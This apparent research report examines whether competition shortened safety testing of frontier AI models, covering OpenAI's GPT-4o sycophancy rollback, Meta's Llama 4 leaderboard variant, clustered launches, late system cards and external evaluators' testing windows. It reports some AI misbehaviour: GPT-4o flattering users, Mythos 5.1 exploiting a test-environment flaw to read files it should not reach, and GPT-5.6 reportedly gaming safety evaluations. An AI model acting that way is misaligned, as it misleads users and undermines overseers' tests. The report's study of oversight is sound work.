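None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The testers who noticed a problem were mostly worried about tone and style. Managers gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

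More days of the same testing could have made that choice look even safer, because the test measured what users liked and they liked flattery. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of the old version's answers and 82 per cent of the flattering version's. With 1,000 ratings of each version, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests, so the longer test would have given much firmer evidence that users preferred the flattering version.

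OpenAI would first have had to decide that flattery was worth measuring, but software could then have run a test within hours. OpenAI could have written 100 plainly bad plans, presented each one to the old and new versions of GPT-4o as the user's own idea, and counted how many each version praised. If the old version praised 20 and the new one 45, the difference would be far too large to blame on chance.

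Extra time could have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate what the testers had sensed. A much longer user trial might also have shown people tiring of the praise. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI did not disclose how long the trial lasted.

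Neither explanation mentions a deadline or a rival. Competition may still have affected the update, because a company that competes for users has a reason to train its model on what they like. That pressure affects what training rewards and which trial results count as a success, not how long testing lasts, so it could produce the same mistake even with ample time for testing.

The update's faults became obvious soon after its release. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched how people used the model for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the faulty version had been widely available for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

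OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it might let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. The blocking rule matters most here because it could have allowed the testers' unease to stop the update. OpenAI did not set a minimum testing period, and nothing in its account suggests that one would have prevented the failure.

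### Llama 4's leaderboard score

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download them. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

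LMArena users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into scores, using a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 20 points should win about 53 per cent.

People could not download the version that earned 1417. Meta attributed the score in its announcement to an "experimental chat version", which its documentation described as optimised for conversation, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In these, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. Interconnects' *Llama 4* criticised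 Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed above it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The fall exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have almost the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release, on an index that combines many tests. That is a respectable result, though Meta had presented Maverick as a leading model.

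Critics also accused Meta of training its models on the questions in benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and said the company would never do it. He blamed the uneven quality that users saw on a need to "stabilize implementations", meaning the software setups that run the model. If he was right, Meta launched before those setups worked properly, which would suggest hurry, though it concerns the product's quality and not its safety. Meta did admit using a special version for the leaderboard, and a spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

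Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used samples of LMArena contests to identify 27 private Meta models in March alone. Another 16 on LMArena's image leaderboard brought the total to 43. LMArena allowed some companies to test many versions privately and publish only their preferred score. Google had ten private versions between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

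This practice raises scores even if every version is equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Scores can vary more when the versions really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

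The paper's simulations are less reliable on the size of the effect. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another about 50 points from 20. Many of the researchers also worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to LMArena about how it treated Cohere's models. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not tell how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Chance alone would not explain the drop from second to 32nd, since the two versions answered in visibly different styles.

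LMArena updated its policies after the dispute, saying it wanted to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluations. The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken the old rules. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every score and limiting how many private variants each company could have at a time, for example to three.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, confirmed part of the criticism. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account suggests that the practice went beyond LMArena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing a different model for each test is not the same as training on the test questions. The Decoder reported that LeCun was leaving to start his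 own company, so he was freer to speak but also had a reason to distance himself from the failure. He added that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

### Looking good and skipping safety tests

Meta was clearly under pressure from competitors. *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups* (Huang) reported just before the launch that Meta was "scrambling" to reach the front of the field, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had raised expectations. Yet this pressure had delayed Llama 4, which Meta postponed at least twice, partly because it did worse than the company had hoped on reasoning and maths. *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* (Jaiswal, 2025) reported that Meta also worried the model was worse than OpenAI's at spoken conversation. Asked why Meta had released the models on a Saturday, Zuckerberg said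 "that's when it was ready."

A company that wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to test more, as Meta did with its 27 variants, and to delay a launch until the scores improve. Fear of losing customers with each day of delay can have the opposite effect, because it gives a company a reason to drop any test that does not improve the product. The leaderboard dispute is good evidence that Meta felt pressure to look good, but almost no evidence about whether it felt pressure to skip safety tests.

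Meta's Llama 4 announcement describes manual and automated red-teaming, including a system that imitates moderately skilled attackers over several turns of conversation so that human experts can concentrate on newer risks. It gives no dates, durations or results for this work, though it does give figures for political bias, such as a fall in refusals on debated topics from 7 per cent to below 2 per cent.

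Meta's pursuit of a high score could still have shortened safety testing. The name of the leaderboard version included "03-26", which probably stands for 26 March, ten days before the launch. If Meta was still adjusting the public version then too, its red-teamers had at most ten days with the final model. No source reports that this happened. Checking this would require the dates on which Meta froze the public version and began its last safety tests.

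Outsiders caught the mismatch because they could download the public version and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. A similar mismatch in a safety test would be much harder to catch, because companies rarely give outsiders the version they tested. Because Maverick had been openly released, Meta also could not withdraw it as OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, ran mainly in the company's own products when it launched in April 2026, although Meta hoped to make later versions open.

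### What the companies left out

OpenAI explained its failed GPT-4o update twice within days. The first explanation described a training mistake. Only the second, on 2 May, disclosed that testers had sensed a problem and that managers had decided to launch anyway. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, called the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. Without the second, outsiders would probably have concluded that nobody had noticed a problem before the release.

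Google's public explanation has a similar gap. In it, Raghavan discussed tuning, while the remarks about poor testing and launch processes came from Brin's informal talk and Pichai's note to staff. At Meta, the frankest statement came from someone who was leaving. In all three cases, leaders revealed more about the company's decisions to other audiences, or later, than in the official explanation.

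None of the companies published how much testing it had planned, how much it completed, or whether anyone had asked for more time, and the lack of such information is not evidence that they had enough time. Blaming the wrong test is also convenient, since a company can promise a new test without promising to slow down. Haste would be harder to fix, and admitting it would be more useful to someone suing the company. The wrong-test explanation is still strong for Gemini and GPT-4o, because it rests partly on the faults themselves, which a short, well-aimed test could have found.

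Developers are also most likely to explain faults like these publicly, because a screenshot of an absurd picture or a fawning reply spreads within hours. They have little reason to publish an account of a dangerous ability that their tests missed and few people noticed, although a shortage of time could matter much more in such a case than it did in these launches.

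## How one company's release date moves another's

Google and OpenAI did not mention rivals when they explained their failed launches, but release dates are public, so anyone can see that one launch came soon after another. Learning whether the second company had planned to launch later is much harder and usually takes an earlier announcement or a leak.

| Rival's launch | What followed | Gap | Earlier plan, if known |
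|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January | 11 days | Around the end of January |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's deep research, 2 February | 13 days | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 days | Later in December, according to anonymous sources |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | Minutes | Unknown |
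| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 2 days | Unknown |

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's promise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later, as alarm about R1 spread through the American industry, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the model impressive for its price in a post and added, "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reported. Chief executives rarely admit in public that they will change their schedule because of a competitor. OpenAI launched two products within six days of the post.

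R1 almost certainly did not change the release date of OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o3-mini. In December, OpenAI had said it would launch o3-mini around the end of January, according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman thanked outside safety testers, said OpenAI had finalised a version and promised it in about two weeks, as Windows Central (2025) reported. It came out 14 days later.

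Some outside testers had little time with o3-mini. OpenAI invited applications on 20 December and closed them on 10 January, according to Willison's notes from the announcement. Anyone who applied on the last day had at most a week before OpenAI finalised the model and three weeks before it launched. R1 cannot have caused the short testing time, because OpenAI set those dates a month before R1 was released.

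Deep research is a better candidate. OpenAI had not announced a date for this tool, which spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3, the full-sized model that OpenAI had planned to release shortly after o3-mini. The finished o3 came out on 16 April, 73 days after paying customers got the early version through deep research. OpenAI may have brought deep research forward because of R1, or it may always have meant to launch the tool first. Altman did not name the releases he had in mind. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) suggested that he meant o3, which came out later than planned.

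Despite the delay to o3, some testers had less than a week with it, according to the Financial Times report in April. A developer can delay a launch by months and still leave little time for the last round of testing if it spends the extra time on training.

R1 also influenced OpenAI in ways mostly unrelated to release dates. The company credited R1 when it decided to show users more of its models' reasoning. AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that Altman said OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" over open-source AI and needed a new strategy. But the company did not release gpt-oss, its answer to downloadable models like R1, until August.

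Among other American companies, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro on 5 February, 16 days after R1, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, 35 days after R1. Models like these take months to develop, so R1 could have changed their launch dates by days or weeks at most, and the dates alone do not show that it did. Meta released Llama 4, which it had postponed repeatedly, 75 days after R1, and R1 may have delayed it by raising expectations.

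### Gemini 3, the "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff the "code red" memo, which called for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by the Associated Press (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and was willing to delay AI agents and advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

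OpenAI executives told reporters that they had been working on GPT-5.2 for "many months" and that it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, acknowledged that the code red had helped with the release but said "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Fortune, 2025).

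An article from the week before the launch, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, contradicts Simo. Its anonymous sources said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but was now aiming for 9 December because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on 11 December, so the sources clearly knew the current schedule. They probably knew the original plan too, although the launch date is not evidence of that. Simo had a reason to play down the pressure, because OpenAI would look weaker if it seemed to be reacting to Google. If the sources were right, the release moved forward by at most 20 days, since the original date was also in December.

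The sources also described GPT-5.2 as ready to release, so the change may have cut little or no testing. Some employees seem to have disagreed. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, they reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the launch to allow more time to improve the model. Improving it could mean better answers or fewer errors, not necessarily more safety tests. GPT-5.2 is therefore the best evidence among these cases that a rival's launch moved a release date, but it does not show that anyone cut a safety test.

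### Launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Neither company had time to cut its testing in response to the other's launch, but either could have cut it earlier if it had heard or guessed the other's date. Both may also have chosen that Thursday because the Super Bowl was three days later. OpenAI used the game to advertise its Codex app.

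On Tuesday, September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Meta and Google each updated a model on Wednesday, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story, Altman said that every company was updating its models faster, partly because people had come back from their summer holidays.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra at first. Only some organisations got the model when it was announced on the 3rd, and other paying customers were to get it over the following days (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A company can match a rival's date with an announcement and still make most users wait, which leaves some time for checks.

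Anthropic and OpenAI again launched models within hours of each other on 22 September, shortly after both chief executives had called for a slowdown at the frontier. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as cheaper alternatives to the companies' flagships rather than major advances in capability. Anthropic told Fortune that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date and that outside groups had evaluated it. If that is accurate, a company can release a model during a price war without testing it less than its predecessors, though "rigorous" could refer to the number of tests, their difficulty or the time they took.

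The two companies twice released models within a day of each other. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and an update to GPT-6 both came out on 7 October. The close timing is weak evidence that the companies were reacting to each other, because Anthropic had already said on 22 September that Sonnet and Haiku would follow within weeks. GPT-6.1 Sol also arrived only seven days after GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI was almost certainly working on it before Anthropic launched Sonnet.

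### Why launches bunch together

Some launches coincide by chance. If two companies each released 12 models a year on random days from Tuesday to Thursday, they would have a 63 per cent chance of sharing at least one launch day. The chance of sharing three or more would be only 5 per cent, but Anthropic and OpenAI had shared three by early October 2026. That result depends heavily on what counts as a release. If counting small updates brought each company to 20 releases a year, chance alone would produce two or three shared days. Reporters also write about the days when launches coincide and ignore the others.

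The more companies there are, the harder it is to launch without appearing to follow one. If three rivals each release a model a month at random, another company's launch has about an even chance of coming within a week after one of theirs.

Companies' release dates can also fall close together because the companies face the same conditions. They buy new generations of chips at about the same time, so their large training runs can finish together. Their researchers learn of the same methods and move between the same employers, which gives the companies similar training cycles. Holidays and conferences affect everyone, although a company can also pick its date because of a rival's conference, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. Investors can matter as much as rivals. Anthropic was approaching its stock market flotation when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to *Anthropic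 debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI was also moving towards a listing, so both had reason to show progress that autumn whether or not the other launched anything.

Release dates are hardest to interpret when a company may be holding back a finished model until it can get the most publicity. Transformer wrote that ChatGPT's new image mode "completely stole the thunder" from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released the same week in March 2025. A company that can do this to a rival on purpose will keep a tested product ready. Its launch will then follow the rival's very quickly, even though its testers may have had more time than they needed. A gap of minutes or hours is therefore weaker evidence of rushed testing than a gap of two or three weeks, which is long enough for a company to change its plan and cut some of the planned work.

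### System cards that came late

Safety documents are another sign of haste, because someone has to write them in the last days before a launch. Two of the products below launched in crowded weeks with a card published the same day, and the others did not.

| Product | Launch | System card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January | None |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
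| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August | Up to 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November | None |

The contrast between o3-mini and deep research fits the idea that OpenAI had long planned the first but hurried the second. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI may have treated deep research's later release on cheaper plans as the real launch. The tool went first to subscribers paying $200 a month, and The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI planned to extend it to cheaper plans if its safety measurements stayed stable. Willison (2025) noted in *Deep research System Card* that the card appeared on the day the tool reached those plans.

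OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company did rigorous safety testing before the first subscribers got access. OpenAI published the card 23 days after that, and until then customers had to take the testing on trust. OpenAI rated the tool "medium" in all four of its risk categories, including biological and other weapons, and "medium" was the highest rating at which its rules allowed a release.

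Google's delay drew more criticism because the company had made public promises. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought the missing card broke commitments Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short card a week later. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the card's lack of detail suggested Google "hadn’t finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He said Google might instead have finished the tests but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to every user.

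The card partly supports the second explanation. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that a detailed technical report would follow once it made the 2.5 series generally available, and it was then calling the model a "preview". But Google wrote this after the criticism had begun, so it could be either a policy or an excuse. A longer report followed in late June. According to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers still accused Google of a breach of trust in August, and the company replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. The dates those checks ended would show which of Bankston's explanations was right.

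*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, GPT-4.1 would get no card of its own because it was "not a frontier model". Under that rule, a later release date would not have produced a card either. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models, so the rule also gives it an easy way to save time. Some results came out in May, when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT and software developers had already been using it for a month. According to VentureBeat, the model did well against jailbreaks written by people, with a score of 0.96, but scored only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini.

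Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported eight days after the launch in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said that nobody outside the company could tell what safety training the model had received. OpenAI, a competitor, had also released a model without a safety report three months earlier, but Barak's complaint was fair. When Microsoft evaluated Grok 4 for its cloud service, it found the model less aligned than the others it had tested and offered there, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

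Even a late model card can reveal little about whether testing was adequate. xAI published its first model card together with a risk framework, under which it would accept a model that lied in just under half the cases of MASK, a test of honesty. ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic kinds of misalignment. In November, xAI dated its Grok 4.1 card to launch day, the day before Gemini 3 came out, and described the testing as "largely similar" to that for Grok 4. That card was on time, but its date does not show how long the tests took.

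### What an internal schedule would add

A company's own release plans could answer most of these questions. For GPT-5.2, the useful ones would be the last plan OpenAI wrote before 18 November and the plan it was following in December. Suppose the November plan had safety tests ending on 8 December and a launch on 22 December. Moving the launch to 11 December would then have cut no testing, only 11 days of waiting and publicity. If the tests had been due to end on 18 December, the same move would have removed their last seven days.

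The plans would need to list the tests as well as the dates, since a team can finish on time by dropping tests. Software schedules change constantly, so moving a launch earlier after a rival's launch suggests competitive pressure only if companies do this less often when rivals haven't launched anything. Researchers could make that comparison with a few dozen plans from several companies. If they had only one plan, they could still read the messages attached to the change to see what reason the managers gave.

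Competitive pressure can shorten testing without changing a company's schedule. A company that expects a rival to launch in May might plan just one week of testing from the start. Detecting this would require the testers' own estimates of how long they needed, written before they knew the release date. OpenAI employees' requests to delay GPT-5.2 might contain similar evidence, if the employees explained what they wanted to fix.

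## Release intervals and testing windows in numbers, 2022 to 2026

Companies do not publish the internal schedules that would show whether a launch cut into planned tests. Two sets of public figures offer a rough substitute: the time between a company's major launches, and the time external evaluators had with a model before its release.

### How often companies launch a flagship

The interval between flagship releases depends heavily on what counts as a flagship. The table below counts the first model of each new generation that a company released for general use, dated from when the first customers got access. A new generation means a new name, such as GPT-4o or o1, or a version number at least 0.5 higher, as in the move from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5. The table leaves out smaller updates, cheaper versions of a current flagship and models built for one purpose, such as coding. Google's list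 starts with Gemini.

The figures in brackets are the days since the same company's previous flagship. Each year's median covers all intervals that ended that year.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 30 November | – | – | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4, 14 March (104) | Claude, 14 March; Claude 2, 11 July (119) | Gemini 1.0, 6 December | 112 days |
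| 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May (426); o1-preview, 12 September (122) | Claude 3, 4 March (237); Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June (108) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February (71); Gemini 2.0, 11 December (300) | 180 days |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February (168); o3, 16 April (48); GPT-5, 7 August (113) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May (336); Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September (130) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March (104); Gemini 3, 18 November (238) | 130 days |
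| 2026 | GPT-5.5, April (about 255); GPT-6 Astra, 3 September (about 135) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June (253) | Gemini 4, no confirmed date | About 250 days |

By this count, the intervals between flagship releases have not steadily shortened, but the medians are fragile. The 2023 median rests on two intervals, and the first would be far longer if it were counted from GPT-3.5's release to developers instead of ChatGPT's launch. The 2026 median rests on three intervals, none from Google. The rule also excludes some models arbitrarily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly misses inclusion, and counting it would split Anthropic's 336-day gap into 249 and 87 days.

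The intervals are shorter if smaller releases count too. OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but released seven other leading models in between, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which works out to one launch about every 110 days. It took 392 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 and released at least five others in between, or one about every 65 days.

Anthropic sped up even more. It launched a new or updated leading model every 111 days on average between Claude 3 and Claude Opus 4. That average fell to 55 days between Opus 4 and Fable 5, because Anthropic also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and four more versions of Opus. Both companies now launch roughly twice as often as before, mostly by releasing more models within each generation.

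Frequent launches don't necessarily shorten testing, because a company can test one model while it trains the next. They are harder to keep up with for evaluators who work with several companies. If three companies each launch a model every 110 days, an evaluator invited to test them all gets a new one about every five weeks. If they each launch one every 60 days, the evaluator gets a new one every 20 days on average, and would fall further behind with each launch if it wanted three weeks per model. The evaluator's time with each model could shrink even if no company had launched earlier than planned.

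### How long external evaluators had

GPT-4 is the usual example of long testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, launched ChatGPT on an older model that November, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The seven months from August to March include recruitment, and OpenAI did not state how long any one expert had with the model. The Financial Times reported six months of testing for GPT-4, which fits within this period.

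*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), collects public statements about how long external evaluators had access to later models. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. Most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's own report. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gives the same dates as the list for its work on GPT-5.5.

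The list's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits "Stein et al." with a sentence that appears in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues. They wrote there that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the evaluators' access at one week. UK AISI got the model on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch, so both descriptions could be right if one refers to access and the other to testing.

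The next table combines the list with later disclosures. US CAISI is the American government's counterpart to UK AISI.

| Model and launch | External evaluator | Disclosed time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began seven months before; no access time |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About ten weeks for the whole programme |
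| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | A week or less |
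| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | US CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | No length given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, SecureBio | No length given |
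| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Testing windows shorten sharply after GPT-4, and most then last between a few days and three weeks. Part of that fall, as in the press comparison of GPT-4 and o3, comes from comparing whole testing programmes with the work of single organisations.

Comparing each evaluator's windows over time is fairer, and the results are mixed. METR's windows grew from about a week for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two or three weeks for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's windows for Anthropic's models shrank from about a week in late 2025 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research had a week or less with Sonnet 4.5 and three days with GPT-6 Astra. These series are short, but they show that testing time did not keep shrinking for every evaluator.

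UK AISI had no window to test Mythos 5.1 before release, and an evaluator who gets a model after launch can no longer influence the safeguards it launches with. The lack of a window may have had little to do with haste. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use the model. Anthropic did report a finding from an outside partner, which saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

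In the two tables, shorter gaps between releases also don't consistently coincide with shorter testing windows, contrary to what a simple account of competition would predict. OpenAI released o3 only 48 days after GPT-4.5, the shortest gap in the first table, yet METR had at least twice as long to test o3 as it had for GPT-4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI's testing window was no shorter. Opus 4.6 followed after a longer gap of 73 days, but the window fell to three working days.

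Some launches also left little time to act on what evaluators found. METR finished evaluating o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it three days later. UK AISI finished testing Opus 4.5 about four days before launch, including a weekend. METR delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release. Three to six days is long enough to adjust a filter or call off a launch, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

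### Which windows become public

Many models had external tests of unknown length, so the disclosed windows may not be typical. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR (2026) described its access in detail, including the final checkpoint, a version without refusals and the model's unedited reasoning, but did not say how long the test lasted. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* does not give a length in its summary either.

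OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account. METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential information, and their review did not change its conclusions. But METR said OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator whose contract sets its access dates may need permission to publish those dates.

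It is hard to tell which way selective reporting of testing windows skews the figures. Companies have a reason not to disclose an embarrassingly short window, but evaluators have more reason to mention a short window than a long one, because it explains why their findings are limited. METR wrote that its work on o3 took place over "only three weeks", and Apollo Research cited its limited window when it warned against reading too much into its results for GPT-6 Astra.

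The table has the least information on Google. Its only Google entry is the "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it has no disclosed window for Gemini 4. This gap is not evidence that Google tests for less time than its rivals.

### Days of access and days of work

An evaluator may spend only part of its access time on testing. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch, but its evaluation took three weeks. If METR had access until launch, the access period would just reach the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice, but the evaluation would fall about a week short. US CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming".

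Weekends also matter when testing windows are this short. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from Thursday 2 April to Thursday 9 April 2026, which is eight days but only six working days. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 also began on a Thursday, so they included about six working days. It had three working days with Opus 4.6, about half as many, but comparing "8 days" with "3 working days" makes the drop look larger.

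The number of working days does not measure effort. Ten people who test for three days do as much work as three people who test for ten, although they have less chance to learn from early results. How fast testers can query the model can matter as much as how many testers there are. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research could send GPT-6 Astra large numbers of requests and see the model's reasoning on two of the three testing days. Apollo ran one test scenario 30,000 times. That is enough to measure a rare behaviour in an existing scenario, but building a new one takes staff time.

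A three-day window also allows less testing as models take on longer tasks. When OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a web browser, it took 29 hours to produce a working attack. The experts then found that the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The total of 41 hours is more than half of a three-day window, which would leave too little time to repeat the test.

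### Which version, and which release

Many evaluators receive several versions of a model, and counting from the first can overstate the time they had with the one that matters. METR tested o1-mini, the smaller model in the o1 release, for 12 days but o1-preview for only the last six of them. Its seven days with GPT-4.5 were spent on an earlier checkpoint. SecureBio divided its eight days with GPT-5.5 between two checkpoints. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and has indicated that its real testing time was shorter than the 12 days between the first version and the launch. (It declined to give a formal assessment.)

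Access to an extra version of a model can also improve a test. Anthropic, for example, gives some evaluators both a helpful-only version and the ordinary one, though evaluators who test both have to divide the available days between them.

The end of the window can be just as unclear. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The wider release followed on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. SecureBio measured the model's abilities before 26 June but tested its biology safeguards only afterwards, so any safeguard testing done before 9 July fell between the two releases. The choice of launch date can therefore add up to 13 days to the measured window.

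### Internal testing

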